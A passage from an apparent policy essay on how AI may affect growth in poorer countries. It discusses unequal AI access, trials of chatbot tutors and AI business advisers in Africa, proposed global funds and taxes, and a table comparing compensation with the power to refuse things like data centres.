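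Trammell dates this catch-up growth to the past 75 years or so, but *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2022) found that poorer countries did not reliably grow faster than richer ones until around 2000. A trend this recent might end for reasons other than AI, so slower growth in poor countries would not prove that AI had caused it.

A country might still attract robot factories with cheap land or sunshine, as the Gulf states are attracting data centres with their energy. But foreign owners would receive most of the income unless the country taxed it. Natural resources offer limited help, because their share of world income is small and foreigners own a large part of them in many poor countries (about half in South Africa).

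Access to AI is already uneven. The New York Times's *The Global A.I. Divide* (2025) reports that Oxford researchers found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries. A country without one can still rent computing power from abroad, but it pays in foreign currency and the supplier's government can cut off its access. The gap in use is smaller. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that 24.7 percent of working-age people in richer countries used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 percent in poorer ones.

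The World Bank expects AI to help poor countries create "more and better jobs". Simet (2026), in *AI Has a Labor Problem*, doubts this will happen without strong regulation, because of what has happened to people who find work through apps. The best evidence for the World Bank's optimism comes from schools, where a chatbot can provide tutoring that few families could afford. Henkel and colleagues (2024) tested a WhatsApp maths tutor with about 1,000 pupils in Ghana. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* reports that an hour a week for eight months raised scores by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 64th percentile.

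In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone and colleagues (2025) studied a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which pupils used a chatbot with a teacher's guidance. They found gains of about 0.3 standard deviations, but the comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching.

AI advice helps some businesses and hurts others. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which a random group of small-business owners in Kenya received an AI adviser. The adviser made no difference on average. Owners who had been doing well did about 15 percent better, while those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse, perhaps because they asked about harder problems.

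These trials took place in economies that need human workers, so they don't refute Trammell. Better maths teaching makes a future nurse or electrician more productive. If machines did all the work, the same lessons would still be worth having but would no longer raise a country's income much. Poor countries may therefore gain from cheap AI for years before the argument about catch-up growth applies, if it ever does.

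Proposals to share the gains across borders are small or voluntary. UN Secretary-General António Guterres suggested in 2025 that a global fund to help poorer countries use AI could start with $1 billion to $3 billion. Even $3 billion would be about $4 for each of the roughly 700 million people in low-income countries. The fund could pay for training and some computing power but could not replace lost growth. A windfall clause could produce far more, but no leading company is bound by one.

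GiveDirectly's trials in Kenya show that foreign money can reach poor households and help them. The difficulty is getting rich countries to pay. Trammell thinks a global tax on capital would be harder to agree on as automation advances, because a country that stayed out could attract enough investment to outgrow the others. Voters in rich countries also tend to put their own citizens first. The Sanders bill, described earlier, would pay only Americans, although AI companies earn money around the world.

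### Compensation and the power to refuse

The table sorts the main protections by what affected people can do with them.

| Protection | Can people act before the harm? | Can they prevent it? | Do they get money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | No | No | Yes |
| Moderators' lawsuits | No | Only by deterring other employers | If they win or settle |
| Union agreement on AI | Yes | Yes, while employers need them | Often |
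| Air-pollution permit with a hearing | Yes, if officials enforce it | Officials decide | No |
| Local vote on a data centre | Yes | Yes | If they bargain for it |
| Electricity tariff for data centres | Through a regulator's hearings | The regulator decides | No, but it limits their bills |
| Human review of an automated decision | Usually not | They may get it reversed | Not usually |
| Global AI fund | No | No | Mostly as training or equipment |

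Compensation is worth having even when the people who receive it have no say in decisions. A clerk who has lost a job needs this month's rent more than a seat on a committee. But someone has to prove the harm and someone else has to pay, and both have taken years in Kenya and the Netherlands.

A town's power to refuse planning permission may survive further automation better than a union's power to strike, provided that national governments don't overrule it. The town's power doesn't depend on anyone's job, because a data centre needs land, water and a grid connection however few people work in it. But a company can build in the next county, so several towns would have to agree on common terms to get much more than a single town could.

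Countries without AI companies face the same problem on a larger scale. A small country that bans a foreign chatbot or demands a share of its profits may lose access. A large group of countries could bargain better, since together they have many of the world's future customers and some of the minerals that chips require. They would have more leverage before automation makes those customers, and the people who label data, less important to AI companies.
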